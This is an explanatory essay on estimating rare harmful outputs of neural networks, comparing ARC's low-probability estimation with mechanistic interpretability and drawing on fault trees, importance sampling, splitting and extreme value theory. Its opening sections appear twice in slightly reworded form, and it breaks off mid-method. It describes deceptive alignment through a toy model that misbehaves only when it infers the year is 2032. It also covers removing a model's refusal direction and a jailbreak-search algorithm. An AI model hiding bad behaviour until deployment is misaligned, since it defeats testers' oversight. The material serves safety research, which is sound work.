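# Whether rare-output estimation needs less understanding of a network than mechanistic interpretability

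## What are the two research programmes, and what would "less understanding" mean?

A neural network is a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights automatically until the network does well on a set of examples, so nobody writes down the rules that the finished network follows. Developers find out what it does mostly by running it, which works for common behaviour but fails for a harmful output that appears once in a billion inputs.

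Two research programmes study the network itself instead. Mechanistic interpretability explains a network's behaviour by identifying its internal features and the computations that connect them, usually in terms a person can follow. Rare-output estimation is narrower. It estimates the probability that a network gives a specified output on random inputs, when that probability is too small to measure by running the network and counting. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit founded by Paul Christiano, has done much to develop this second programme and calls it low-probability estimation. Its researchers have argued that estimating this probability requires less understanding of the network than interpretability researchers usually seek. Critics, including a former ARC researcher, doubt that less understanding would be enough.

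### A probability too small to count

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) starts with a network M, a formally specified distribution D over its inputs, and a yes-or-no property C of its outputs. The task is to estimate, with a reasonable amount of compute, the probability that C(M(x)) = 1 when x is drawn from D.

The property can be as simple as "the next word is a particular word", or it can be fairly complex. Wu and Hilton suggest turning "M writes buggy code" into a formal event by giving M's output to another language model, asking whether the code contains bugs, and checking whether the reply ends in yes. For catastrophic actions, the problem statement assumes a working test, although ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* says that nobody yet knows how to build one with the right properties.

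The obvious method is sampling, which means running the network on random inputs and counting how often the output occurs. Suppose n independent runs produce no failure at all. If the true failure rate is p, a clean record of that length has probability (1 − p)^n. The largest p that still gives a clean record 5 per cent of the time solves

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

After n runs without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate, p, is about 3/n. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n.

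In *Low Probability Estimation* (2025), the former ARC researcher David Matolcsi imagines a budget of 10,000 runs. If all of them are clean, the bound is about 3 in 10,000, and the runs give almost no information about where below that the true rate lies. A tester would see 10,000 clean runs about 90 per cent of the time if the true rate were 1 in 100,000, and practically always if it were one in a trillion. Someone who began at even odds between those two rates would end at roughly 52 to 48 in favour of the lower one. Reducing the bound to one in a trillion would take three trillion clean runs.

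### Why a rare failure matters

Rare failures matter partly because people query language models billions of times a day, so even rare worst-case behaviour will occur, as Angell, Singhal and colleagues point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. At one billion queries a day, a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 means 10,000 failures a day, while a rate of one in a trillion means about one failure every 1,000 days. The 10,000-run test cannot distinguish between these two rates.

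A failure that almost never occurs on the test distribution can also become common on another one, because users search for inputs that trigger it (as with "jailbreaks", prompts that get round a model's safety training) or because circumstances change after release. ARC worries most about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during testing and badly afterwards. Hilton's (2025) talk *Low probability estimation* gives a toy example of a model that infers the current year from the documents it receives and behaves normally unless it concludes that the year is 2032. Testers could try to forge documents from 2032, but a capable model may spot the inconsistencies. It would be easier to define a broad distribution of documents, with the president's name and other uncertain details filled in at random, so that a small fraction would pass as genuine. Sampling would probably never find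 one of these, but an estimator that uses the network's internal structure might still detect that the model has a separate branch for 2032.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives a simple example of how structure can be used to estimate a probability too small to measure by counting. Suppose an analysis of the network and the test shows that the bad output occurs exactly when three conditions hold together, that each holds on one input in a million, and that the three are independent. Then the probability is (10⁻⁶)³ = 10⁻¹⁸. A few million runs are enough to roughly measure how often each condition holds, whereas direct sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to see all three together once.

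That calculation relies almost entirely on the assumption that the three conditions are independent. If one hidden computation drove all three, so that they always occurred together, the true probability would be 10⁻⁶, and the estimate would be too low by a factor of a trillion. So the method needs some knowledge of the network's internals, but how much is disputed.

### What interpretability researchers look for

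In mechanistic interpretability, a feature is a pattern in the network's internal activity that corresponds to some property of the input. It is occasionally a single neuron, but more often a direction in the space of activations, the intermediate numbers that the network computes between input and output. A circuit is a set of features and the connections through which some of them produce others. In Hilton's toy model, an interpretability researcher would hope to find features for the dates and names in the documents, a feature for the inferred year, and the connection from that feature to the change in behaviour.

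The most ambitious version of mechanistic interpretability is full reverse engineering, which would explain every mechanism in a network completely enough that the explanation could in principle replace the network. In most projects, researchers trace the features that matter for one behaviour and do not analyse the rest. For large language models, researchers so far have only partial accounts of this kind.

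A partial account of a network can be quite good and still leave out what matters for a rare output. Many researchers extract features with a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that learns to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a long list. It is trained on activations recorded while the original network runs on sampled inputs. If catastrophic inputs are rare, ARC observes, the recordings will probably contain none of them, and the resulting features may carry no information about the catastrophe. The autoencoder can therefore miss the same rare cases that sampling misses, which it was supposed to help find.

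ARC describes interpretability as a plausible path to good tail estimates, and hopes that work on estimation might in turn automate parts of interpretability. It therefore does not see the two programmes simply as rivals. The disagreement is about what an estimator can leave out.

### The claim and the worry

Christiano's ARC post *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors* is about explaining model behaviour in general, not only rare outputs. He noted that interpretability researchers often want explanations that are small or that people can comprehend. He thought finding a human-comprehensible explanation was "likely to be a significantly higher bar" than finding any explanation at all.

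His example was GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters. One might hope to explain some regularity in its behaviour, say the correlation between the words "happy" and "smile", with an argument that itself takes up to 175 billion parameters to write down. No person could read such a thing. A computer might nonetheless search for it while training the model, much as training searches for the weights. (Christiano did not think explanations are always smaller than the systems they explain. He gave a counterexample from the Game of Life, a grid of cells with very simple rules and very complicated regularities, and fell back on the weaker hope that finding an explanation costs no more than finding and running the model.)

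Hilton concedes that "explanation" may be a poor term for what ARC has in mind, which is a formal object that is given to an algorithm and that no human necessarily understands. It counts as an explanation only because it lets the algorithm deduce an estimate. Since people may be unable to read these explanations, ARC needs another way to tell good ones from bad ones. One of its proposals is surprise accounting, a scheme based on counting bits.

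Christiano hedged the claim more than its short form suggests. He described a deliberately crude case in which a researcher finds a single neuron that represents a model's belief that a person is standing in front of a camera. He thought finding that neuron is the hard part of explaining why the model predicts a face in the picture, and the difficulty is the same if the belief is represented by a direction or a complicated function of many activations. On this view, ARC's plan still needs progress on some core problems of interpretability. He also acknowledged that the plan might be *more* ambitious than ordinary interpretability, since an explanation that satisfies a person's intuition may fail as a formal argument.

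The opposing worry is that a good estimate of a tail probability requires reverse engineering the whole network. Christiano anticipated a version of it, in which a sceptic says that ARC has merely moved the hard part of the alignment problem into "finding explanations". He replied that once someone has a formal definition of an explanation, finding one becomes a well-posed search problem, and that this is progress even if the search proves intractable. I think a sceptic can grant all of this and still object that the search is for a complete account of the network.

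## What are the two research programmes, and what would "less understanding" mean?

A neural network is a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network does well on a set of examples, so nobody writes the rules it follows. Developers learn what the network does mostly by running it, which works for common behaviour but fails for a harmful output that appears once in a billion inputs.

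Two research programmes study the network's insides instead. Mechanistic interpretability explains a network's behaviour by identifying its internal features and the computations that connect them, usually in terms a person can follow. Rare-output estimation aims more narrowly to estimate the probability that a network gives a specified output on random inputs, when that probability is too small to measure by running the network and counting. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that Paul Christiano founded, has done much to develop rare-output estimation, which it calls low-probability estimation. Its researchers have argued that estimating this probability requires less understanding of the network than interpretability researchers usually seek. Critics, including a former ARC researcher, doubt that it requires less.

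### A probability too small to count

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) defines the problem using a network M that turns inputs into outputs, a formally specified distribution D over inputs, and a yes-or-no property C of the output. The task is to estimate the probability that C(M(x)) = 1 when x is drawn from D, using a reasonable amount of computation.

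The property can be as simple as "the next word is a particular word", or it can be fairly complex. Wu and Hilton suggest making "M writes buggy code" a formal event by giving M's output to another language model, asking whether the code contains bugs, and checking whether the reply ends in yes. For catastrophic actions, the problem statement assumes a working test, although ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* says that its researchers do not yet know how to build one with the right properties.

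The obvious method is sampling, which means running the network on random inputs and counting how often the output occurs. Suppose n independent runs produce no failure at all. If the true failure rate is p, a clean record of that length has probability (1 − p)^n. The largest p that still gives a clean record 5 per cent of the time solves

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

After n runs without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate p is about 3/n. The bound is the solution to (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n.

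In *Low Probability Estimation* (2025), former ARC researcher David Matolcsi imagines a budget of 10,000 runs. The bound is then about 3 in 10,000, and the runs give almost no information about rates below it. A tester would see 10,000 clean runs about 90 per cent of the time if the true rate were 1 in 100,000, and practically always if it were one in a trillion. Someone who began at even odds between those two rates would therefore end at roughly 52 to 48 in favour of the lower one. Lowering the bound to one in a trillion would take three trillion clean runs.

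### Why a rare failure matters

Rare failures matter partly because of query volume. Angell, Singhal and colleagues point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that once people query models billions of times a day, even rare worst-case behaviour will occur. At one billion queries a day, a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 means 10,000 failures daily, while a rate of one in a trillion means one failure in a little under three years. The 10,000-run test cannot distinguish between these two rates.

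A failure that almost never occurs on the test distribution can also become common on another one, either because users search for inputs that trigger it (as they do with "jailbreaks", prompts that get round a model's safety training) or because circumstances differ after release. A particularly hard case is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well while it is being tested and badly once it is not. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, a talk on this work, gives the toy example of a model that infers the current year from the documents it receives and behaves normally unless that year is 2032. Testers could try to forge documents from 2032, but a capable model may detect the inconsistencies. It would be easier to write down a broad distribution, with random choices for the president's name and other uncertain details, in which a small fraction of inputs would pass as genuine.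 Sampling would probably never hit that fraction, but an estimator that uses the network's internal structure might still detect the 2032 behaviour.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives a simple example of how knowing a network's structure can make it possible to estimate a probability too small to measure by sampling. Suppose an analysis of the network and the test shows that the bad output occurs exactly when three independent conditions all hold, and that each holds on one input in a million. Then the probability is (10⁻⁶)³ = 10⁻¹⁸. A few million runs are enough to roughly measure how often each condition holds separately, while direct sampling would need on the order of 10¹⁸ runs to see all three together once.

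That calculation depends heavily on the three conditions being independent. If one hidden computation drove all three, so that they always occurred together, the true probability would be 10⁻⁶, and the estimate would be too low by a factor of a trillion. The method therefore needs some knowledge of the network's insides, and the dispute is over how much it needs.

### What interpretability researchers look for

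In mechanistic interpretability, a feature is a pattern in the network's internal activity that correlates with some property of the input. Occasionally a single neuron carries the feature, but more often it is a direction in the space of activations, the intermediate numbers that the network computes between input and output. A circuit is a set of features and the connections through which some of them produce others. In Hilton's toy model, an interpretability researcher would hope to find features for the dates and names in the documents, another for the inferred year, and the connection from the inferred-year feature to the change in behaviour.

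The most ambitious version of mechanistic interpretability is full reverse engineering, an account of every mechanism in a network that is complete enough to run, in principle, in place of the network. Most projects instead trace the features that matter for one behaviour and leave the rest of the network alone. For large language models, researchers so far have only partial accounts of this kind.

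A partial account of a network can be quite good and still be unsuitable for estimating a rare output. For example, some researchers extract features with a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that learns to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a long list. It is trained on activations recorded from sampled inputs. ARC observes that if catastrophic inputs are rare, the recordings will probably contain none of them, so the features may carry no information about the catastrophe.

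ARC describes interpretability as a plausible path towards good tail estimates, and it hopes that work on estimation might in turn automate parts of interpretability.

### The claim and the worry

In ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors*, Christiano noted that interpretability researchers often want explanations that are small or that people can comprehend. He thought that finding a human-comprehensible explanation was "likely to be a significantly higher bar" than finding any explanation at all. The post is about explaining model behaviour in general, not only rare outputs.

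His example was GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters. One might hope to explain some regularity in its behaviour, say the correlation between the words "happy" and "smile", with an argument that itself takes up to 175 billion parameters to write down. No person could read such a thing. A computer might nonetheless search for it while training the model, much as training searches for the weights. (Christiano did not think explanations are always smaller than the systems they explain. He gave a counterexample from the Game of Life, a grid of cells with very simple rules and very complicated regularities, and fell back on the weaker hope that finding an explanation costs no more than finding and running the model.)

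Hilton concedes that "explanation" may be a poor term for what ARC has in mind, which is a formal object that an algorithm takes as input and that humans may not understand. It is an explanation only in the sense that the algorithm can deduce an estimate from it. Telling good explanations from bad ones is a separate problem, and one of ARC's proposals for it is surprise accounting, a method based on counting bits.

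Christiano hedged the claim more than its short form suggests. He described a deliberately crude case in which a researcher finds a single neuron that represents a model's belief that a person is standing in front of a camera. He thought finding that neuron is the hard part of explaining why the model predicts a face in the picture, and that the same holds if the belief is represented by a direction or some tangled function of many activations. On this view, ARC's plan still needs progress on some of the core problems of interpretability. He also said the plan might be more ambitious than ordinary interpretability, since an explanation that satisfies a person's intuition may fail as a formal argument.

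Those concessions raise the opposite worry, that estimating a tail probability well requires reverse engineering the whole network. Christiano anticipated a similar objection, that ARC has only moved the hard part of alignment into the subproblem of finding explanations. He replied that once someone has a formal definition of an explanation, finding one becomes a well-posed search problem, and that this is progress even if the search proves intractable. A sceptic can accept all of this and still object that the search is for a complete account of the network.

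The worry has force because an omission can distort an estimate of a tail probability even when it has little effect on an average. An account of the network's typical behaviour is just as good without a mechanism that acts on one input in a hundred million. But if the task is to estimate a probability near one in a billion, that mechanism could account for all of it.

Matolcsi asks for the probability that ChatGPT, given ten random words from an English dictionary as a prompt, writes at least 100 words and finishes with "I want to kill you". He argues that so many different unlikely routes lead to that ending that he cannot see how anyone could estimate their combined probability. This is an intuition about difficulty and he offers no proof, but ARC recommends his posts to readers who want to understand the objections to its agenda. Hilton, speaking for the programme, grants much of the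 premise. He says that a trained network contains a lot of structure and that an algorithm of the kind ARC wants has to find and exploit all of it, which is why ARC started with networks whose weights are random.

### Three claims in one phrase

"Less understanding" can mean that an explanation need not be readable by people, need not cover every mechanism, or need not be proved. An explanation can easily meet one of these requirements without meeting another. For example, a computer-checked proof about a network can be certain but unreadable, and a clear explanation of one circuit can leave out nearly everything else in the network.

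ARC's *Competing with sampling* allows an explanation to be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible, because only an algorithm will use it. This is easy to accept as a claim about what an algorithm needs. Without a human reader, the explanation doesn't have to be brief or use familiar concepts, but finding the structure may still take just as much work.

ARC's writings are in tension about how much coverage rare-output estimation needs. In 2024, ARC argued that a useful estimate can ignore a great deal. It said that telling a deceptive model from a benign one only requires noticing that the model would deliberately do harm under some conditions, not working out how often a benign model might do harm by accident. A year later, ARC contrasted the "partial, human understanding" that almost all other interpretability research aims for with its own goal of "full, algorithmic understanding".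 Taken literally, that goal requires more coverage than most interpretability projects require, so the argument that rare-output estimation is less demanding has to rest on something other than coverage.

ARC wants heuristic explanations rather than proofs. These are formal arguments that predict a quantity by assuming independence wherever nobody has shown a dependence, and anyone may revise them when a dependence is found. The motive is partly computational. Accurately estimating the average output of an arbitrary efficiently computable function is at least NP-hard, so researchers expect no fast method to succeed in every case. ARC hopes that estimates good enough to reveal deliberate misbehaviour are easier to obtain. But a best guess carries no guarantee. In the example of the three conditions, an analyst who missed the hidden computation behind them would report 10⁻¹⁸, and nothing in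 the arithmetic would reveal the mistake.

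## How do physicists and engineers estimate rare events without understanding every detail?

Nuclear engineers use the same arithmetic as the three-condition example to estimate how often a reactor will have a serious accident. In fault-tree analysis, they start from the accident, such as a loss of cooling, and work back to the combinations of broken parts and human errors that could cause it. They take each part's failure rate from operating records, multiply the rates of failures that must happen together, and add the results for the alternative combinations.

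Suppose cooling fails only if two pumps both fail, and each pump fails one time in 1,000. If the pumps fail independently, cooling fails one time in a million. But if one in ten pump failures has a cause that disables both pumps, such as a power supply fault or a maintenance error, cooling fails about one time in 10,000 (0.1 × 10⁻³), a hundred times as often. Engineers call these common-cause failures. In 1975, a worker checking for air leaks with a candle at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama started a fire that burned through the cables of several safety systems meant to back one another up. At Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, one tsunami disabled nearly all the emergency generators. Analysts now add an allowance for common causes, but they estimate it from past failures, and the total leaves out any mechanism that nobody has thought of.

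Fault trees suit a power plant because engineers designed it and have the drawings, but nobody has such drawings for what a network learned in training. Physicists and statisticians also have methods that need only a simulator they can run many times or a record of past extremes, rather than a list of mechanisms.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes the rare event common and then corrects for the change. Let p(x) be the real probability density of an input x, and let f(x) be 1 if x causes a failure and 0 otherwise. Choose another distribution q, called the proposal, under which failures are more common. Then

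P(failure) = ∫ f(x) p(x) dx = ∫ f(x) [p(x)/q(x)] q(x) dx.

The right-hand side is an average over draws from q. An analyst can therefore sample from q and count each failure as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1. This gives the right answer on average for any q that can produce every failure that p can.

For example, a standard normal variable exceeds 6 with probability about 10⁻⁹. If the analyst instead draws from a normal distribution centred on 6, about half the draws exceed 6. Each of those draws is weighted by e^(18 − 6x), which is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ at x = 6 and shrinks quickly as x increases. With 10,000 draws, the typical error is about 2.6 per cent of the true value. Plain sampling would need about 1.5 trillion draws to be as accurate.

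The analyst in this example needs to know where the failures are, but not why the variable is sometimes large. Suppose the system also fails when the variable drops below −5, which happens with probability 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ and makes the true failure rate nearly 300 times higher. A draw from the proposal centred on 6 almost never lands below −5 (the chance is about 2 × 10⁻²⁸), so 10,000 draws will still give 10⁻⁹, with the same apparent error of 2.6 per cent. The formula is still correct on average, but only because an extremely small fraction of runs would give an enormous estimate, so a single run will almost certainly miss the failures below −5.

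Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to estimate how often a language model gives a harmful reply to one fixed request. The randomness comes from the model's choice of words, whereas Wu and Hilton choose inputs at random and make the output deterministic. Angell and colleagues sample replies from a less safe version of the same model, which serves as the proposal. To build it, they record the model's activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts and average each set. The difference between the averages is a direction in activation space associated with refusing, which they partly remove while the model runs. They then bring the altered model closer to the original, for example by switching to the original after the opening words of a reply. Both versions assign a probability to any reply, so the importance weights are easy to compute.

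They tested this on five models with publicly available weights, using 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark. Estimates from 1,000 replies per request generally agreed with counts from 10,000 ordinary replies. Across all their tests, importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than counting.

That saving is useful, but 10,000 replies are too few to check an estimate far below 1 in 10,000, and the comparison leaves out requests for which the count was zero. For one request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the method estimates a 5 × 10⁻¹² chance that Microsoft's Phi-4 gives a harmful reply, which is too small to confirm by counting. For a reworded version of the same request, it estimates 1.5 × 10⁻³. Ordinary sampling supports the general finding that wording matters a lot. When the researchers drew 100 replies per request from Llama-3.1-8B,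 11 per cent of the original requests produced at least one harmful reply, compared with 61 per cent of their most harmful rewordings.

This method uses some understanding of the network, because the refusal direction is a feature in the interpretability researcher's sense, but it doesn't require anyone to explain how the model decides to refuse. If the original model sometimes gives harmful replies for a reason unrelated to refusal, the altered model may rarely produce them, as with the failures below −5. The researchers can mix in some of the original model's word probabilities so that every reply remains possible. This keeps the estimate right on average, but a sample of 1,000 replies could still miss these failures entirely.

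### Splitting a rare event into common ones

Physicists developed another method while studying radiation shields. A good shield stops nearly every particle, so a direct simulation spends nearly all its time on particles that never get through. Kahn (1948), in *Particle histories for plane slabs*, looked for a compromise between simulating many simple particle histories and fewer, more complicated ones. In 1951 he and T. E. Harris described a method later called splitting, which copies particles that get deep into the shield and drops those that turn back.

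In the 1960s, *Importance Sampling in Monte Carlo Shielding Calculations* combined splitting with importance sampling and gave results for hydrogen slabs up to 179 mean free paths thick (a mean free path is the average distance between collisions). A neutron has about a 10⁻⁷⁸ chance of crossing the thickest slab without colliding. The physicists knew the rules for a single collision and used simulation to calculate their combined effect. Someone studying a neural network is in a similar position, since the weights specify every step of the computation exactly.

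As L'Ecuyer, Demers and Tuffin explain, importance sampling changes the probabilities in the simulation, while splitting leaves them alone and clones the runs that are heading towards the rare event. To decide which runs to clone, the user needs a score s(x) that rises as x gets closer to failure. With levels L₁ < L₂ < … < L_K, where reaching L_K means failure, and L₀ set below every possible score, the probability of failure is

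P(s ≥ L₁ | s ≥ L₀) × P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ L_K | s ≥ L_(K−1)).

Each factor can be large enough to measure even when the product is tiny.

A random guess opens a lock with a nine-digit code with probability 10⁻⁹. To estimate this probability by sampling, we score each code by the number of correct digits before the first mistake. We draw 10,000 random codes, and about 1,000 will have the correct first digit. We keep those, copy them until there are 10,000 again, and redraw every digit after the first. About a tenth of the new codes will have the correct second digit. We repeat this for each remaining digit, then multiply the nine measured fractions to estimate the probability.

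Each fraction is close to 0.1 and comes from 10,000 codes, so its relative variance is 0.9/(0.1 × 10,000) = 0.0009. The nine relative variances add up to 0.0081, which gives a relative error of 9 per cent. The whole procedure uses 90,000 codes. Plain sampling has a relative variance of about 1/(np) after n draws, so it would need about 1.2 × 10¹¹ draws to reach the same accuracy.

In *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting*, a talk on joint work with Frédéric Cérou, Guyader (2016) shows that the true variance is at least this sum, and equals it if the copies at successive levels are independent. In the lock example, redrawing the remaining digits makes them independent. In most simulations, the user has to move each copy by small random steps, rejecting any step that takes it back below the current level, so the copies stay somewhat alike.

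Guyader also shows that, for a given number of levels, the error is smallest when each level is equally hard to reach from the one before. Adaptive multilevel splitting achieves this by setting the levels during the run, for example at the score that the top tenth of particles have reached. Researchers in several fields introduced adaptive versions in the 2000s, and *Central Limit Theorem for Adaptative Multilevel Splitting Estimators in an Idealized Setting* (2015) lists subset simulation and nested sampling among the other names for them.

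In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018), Webb, Rainforth and colleagues used adaptive splitting to estimate, among other things, how often a small random change to an image makes a neural network classifier give the wrong label. A classifier computes a number for each possible label and chooses the label with the highest number. The score was the highest number for any wrong label minus the number for the correct label. The classifier makes a mistake when the score reaches zero, and a score just below zero is a near miss.

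The most informative test of splitting used a small network with six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification had already proved that 172 of 500 properties of this network could be violated and that the other 328 could not. With 10,000 particles and levels of about 0.1, splitting found violations of all 172 and none of the other 328. Plain sampling with 10 billion inputs missed 8 of the 172. A typical run took about 3 seconds with splitting and about 3 minutes with plain sampling.

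Webb and colleagues also tried an image classifier with about two million parameters. Their estimates matched plain sampling where the errors were common enough to count. Applying the method to a language model is a big step, partly because of the computation required. In the car experiment, they moved each particle 1,000 times per level. At that rate, the one-in-a-billion example takes about 80 million runs instead of 90,000. That is still some 1,500 times fewer than plain sampling needs, but it is a lot for a large model. Text is also harder to change in small steps than an image, and in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) move the model's activations instead.

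### Extrapolating from the worst cases seen

Sometimes engineers have only a record of past events, without a simulator. After the North Sea flood of 1953, the Dutch government's Delta Commission recommended that the dykes of central Holland withstand a sea level expected once in 10,000 years, a period far longer than any tide gauge record.

Extreme value theory gives a reason to extrapolate. For a wide class of distributions, the amount by which an observation exceeds a high threshold u approximately follows a generalised Pareto distribution:

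P(X > u + y | X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

Here σ sets the scale of the tail and ξ sets its shape. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ). A positive ξ gives a heavier tail, and a negative ξ means X has a maximum.

On an imaginary coast, the sea rises above 3 metres about once a year and σ is 25 centimetres. The 10,000-year level is the height at which the formula equals 10⁻⁴. If ξ = 0, this is 3 + 0.25 × ln(10,000), or 5.3 metres. If ξ = 0.1 it is 6.8 metres, and if ξ = −0.1 it is 4.5 metres. A century of records would contain about 100 events above 3 metres, enough to estimate ξ with a standard error of roughly 0.1. Engineers using the same records could therefore justify dykes of very different heights.

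The engineer needs no theory of storms to do this, but the method assumes that the recorded floods and the flood that would overtop the dyke come from the same kind of process. If winter gales caused all the recorded floods, the fitted curve carries no information about tsunamis.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, apply the same idea to requests sent to a language model, using a test of at most 1,000 requests to forecast the worst among tens of thousands. For each test request, they calculate an elicitation probability, p, the probability that the model responds with a particular harmful output. This is much more informative than recording whether one reply was harmful, because some requests may be far more likely than others to produce the harmful output even when the tester sees only refusals.

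The researchers convert each p to a score, −log(−log p), and plot the logarithm of the fraction of requests above each score. They fit a straight line to the ten highest scores and extend it. A straight line on this plot corresponds to ξ = 0, so they assume the shape of the tail rather than estimating it. They motivate this choice theoretically, but the main evidence for it is the accuracy of the forecasts.

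The main experiment used 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 model-written requests for each. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, for two Anthropic models and their base versions. On average the forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude), compared with about 250 (2.4 orders of magnitude) for a method that fits a log-normal curve to all the data.

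The errors varied widely around the average. Jones and colleagues report that 72 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. If that figure and the average cover the same forecasts, the other 28 per cent must have been wrong by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The method underestimated the risk 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for the log-normal fit. An underestimate could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

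To keep costs down, most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, although a model could give the same information in many other words. A smaller test counted replies containing a key term instead, and the forecasts still did well. The researchers never forecast more than three orders of magnitude beyond the test set, and they always drew the test requests and the later requests from the same distribution. A new kind of jailbreak after release could change that distribution, and these tests don't show how well the forecasts would hold up if it did.

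### Near misses

A simulator and a score that ranks near misses can replace a list of mechanisms, but how well this works depends heavily on the score. If the nine-digit lock gives no sign of progress until the whole code is correct, the probability of opening it is still 10⁻⁹, but every wrong code gets the same score. Splitting then has no basis for keeping one code over another, so it does no better than guessing.

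The user might not be able to tell from the result that anything was wrong. Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues (2016), in *Unbiasedness of Some Generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithms*, prove that for a broad family of these algorithms the estimate is right on average, whatever score the user chooses. With the silent lock, the average is right because nearly every run returns an estimate of zero and a very rare run returns one that is far too large.

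A score can also favor paths that don't lead to the rare event. Glasserman, Heidelberger and colleagues show in *A large deviations perspective on the efficiency of multilevel splitting* that the levels have to be consistent with the most likely path to the rare event, and that splitting often falls short of the best possible efficiency even then. If a single quantity has to rise continuously to reach a threshold, it passes through every value in between, so there is only one route. With more dimensions, the particles that score best early on may be following a route that never reaches the event, and the algorithm discards the others. Simonnet and Rolland find in *Computing rare events* that the choice of score becomes critical above one dimension when the random noise is weak, and inputs to a neural network can have thousands of dimensions.

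The classifiers that Webb and colleagues tested already had a good score, because the network computes a number for every label. Hilton's toy model, which misbehaves only when it infers that the year is 2032, may not have one. If the score measures how harmful the output is, a document from 2031 scores no higher than one from 1990, and the model resembles the silent lock. A score based on how strongly the model believes that the year is 2032 would be much better, but someone would first have to find where the network represents that belief, which Christiano considered the hard part.

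## On language models, does searching for triggering inputs beat extrapolating from activations?

A language model, like an image classifier, computes a number for every output it could give, and the number for a particular word measures how close an input comes to producing it. Wu and Hilton used these numbers to compare two ways of estimating the probability of a rare output. Importance sampling searches for inputs that trigger the output, while activation extrapolation fits a distribution to the network's internal activations and calculates the probability from that fit. Importance sampling performed better, although ARC is more hopeful about extrapolation. When Parulekar and Liu later scored the same methods differently, the order changed.

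### The test

Wu and Hilton used three small transformers (the type of network behind most current language models) with 1, 2 and 4 layers. Each model takes a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a number called a logit for each of the 48,262 tokens in its vocabulary. It then outputs the token with the highest logit, so the only randomness is in the choice of input. The "catastrophe" was the model outputting a particular token.

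The experiments used eight input distributions. One produces strings of hexadecimal characters, another produces Python tokens ending with a colon, another produces random English words, and another starts with "He screamed:" or "She screamed:" and continues in capital letters and punctuation. In all eight, each token is drawn independently, so most inputs are gibberish.

Wu and Hilton found the true probabilities by running each model on 2³² random inputs (about 4.3 billion) from each distribution. They then picked 256 target tokens at random from those with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, although hexadecimal strings gave fewer than 256 for the larger models. They developed their methods on four of the distributions and kept the other four for the final test.

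Each method could run the model roughly 2¹⁶ (about 65,000) times. With that many runs, plain sampling has about an even chance of producing a target whose probability is 10⁻⁵, and about a 1 in 150 chance for a target at 10⁻⁷. For most of the targets, plain sampling therefore estimates their probability as zero.

### Two ways to search

Wu and Hilton call their simpler search method Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS). It keeps the tokens independent but changes how often each one appears. If p_i(v) is the original probability of token v at position i, the new probability is

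q_i(v) ∝ p_i(v) · exp(s_i(v)/T).

The score s_i(v) estimates how much the target's logit would rise if v were at position i. The method computes it from the gradient, which measures how the logit responds to small changes in the input, and averages over many inputs. The temperature T controls how strongly the scores affect the new distribution. At T = 1, if one token's score is 3 higher than another's, its probability relative to the other's rises about 20-fold. The method then runs the model on inputs from the new distribution and reweights the successes, as in any importance sampling.

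ITGIS can't favour a combination of tokens. Suppose the target's logit is high only when the last two tokens are the same. If all tokens are equally common, no token raises the logit more than any other on average, so they all get the same score and the distribution doesn't change.

Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) addresses this by scoring the whole input x with the target's logit, M_t(x):

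q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(M_t(x)/T).

Nobody can sample directly from this distribution, so the method takes a random walk through inputs. At each step it picks a position, uses the gradient to propose a promising replacement token, and accepts or rejects the change by a rule that makes the walk visit inputs in proportion to q. Wu and Hilton adapted the proposals from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm for finding jailbreaks. In the matching-tokens example, the walk can change one token to match the other and then stay near such inputs.

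Both methods need the exact probability of each input under the original distribution and use gradients computed through the whole network. Neither needs anyone to identify a feature or say what any layer does.

### Two ways to extrapolate

Wu and Hilton included Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD), the simpler extrapolation method, as a baseline. For each sampled input, GLD records the target's logit minus the highest logit of any token. It treats this difference as roughly Gaussian and calculates how often the target would have the highest logit.

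If the target trails by 12 on average with a standard deviation of 2, it has to make up six standard deviations, which gives a probability of about 10⁻⁹. With a standard deviation of 2.2, the probability would be about 25 times higher. The estimate is also wrong if the tails aren't Gaussian, and Hilton says in his talk *Low Probability Estimation* that a Gaussian fitted to the bulk of the logits didn't capture the tails well.

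Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) makes a weaker assumption. It works on the final-layer activations, just before the model converts them into logits, and has four steps.

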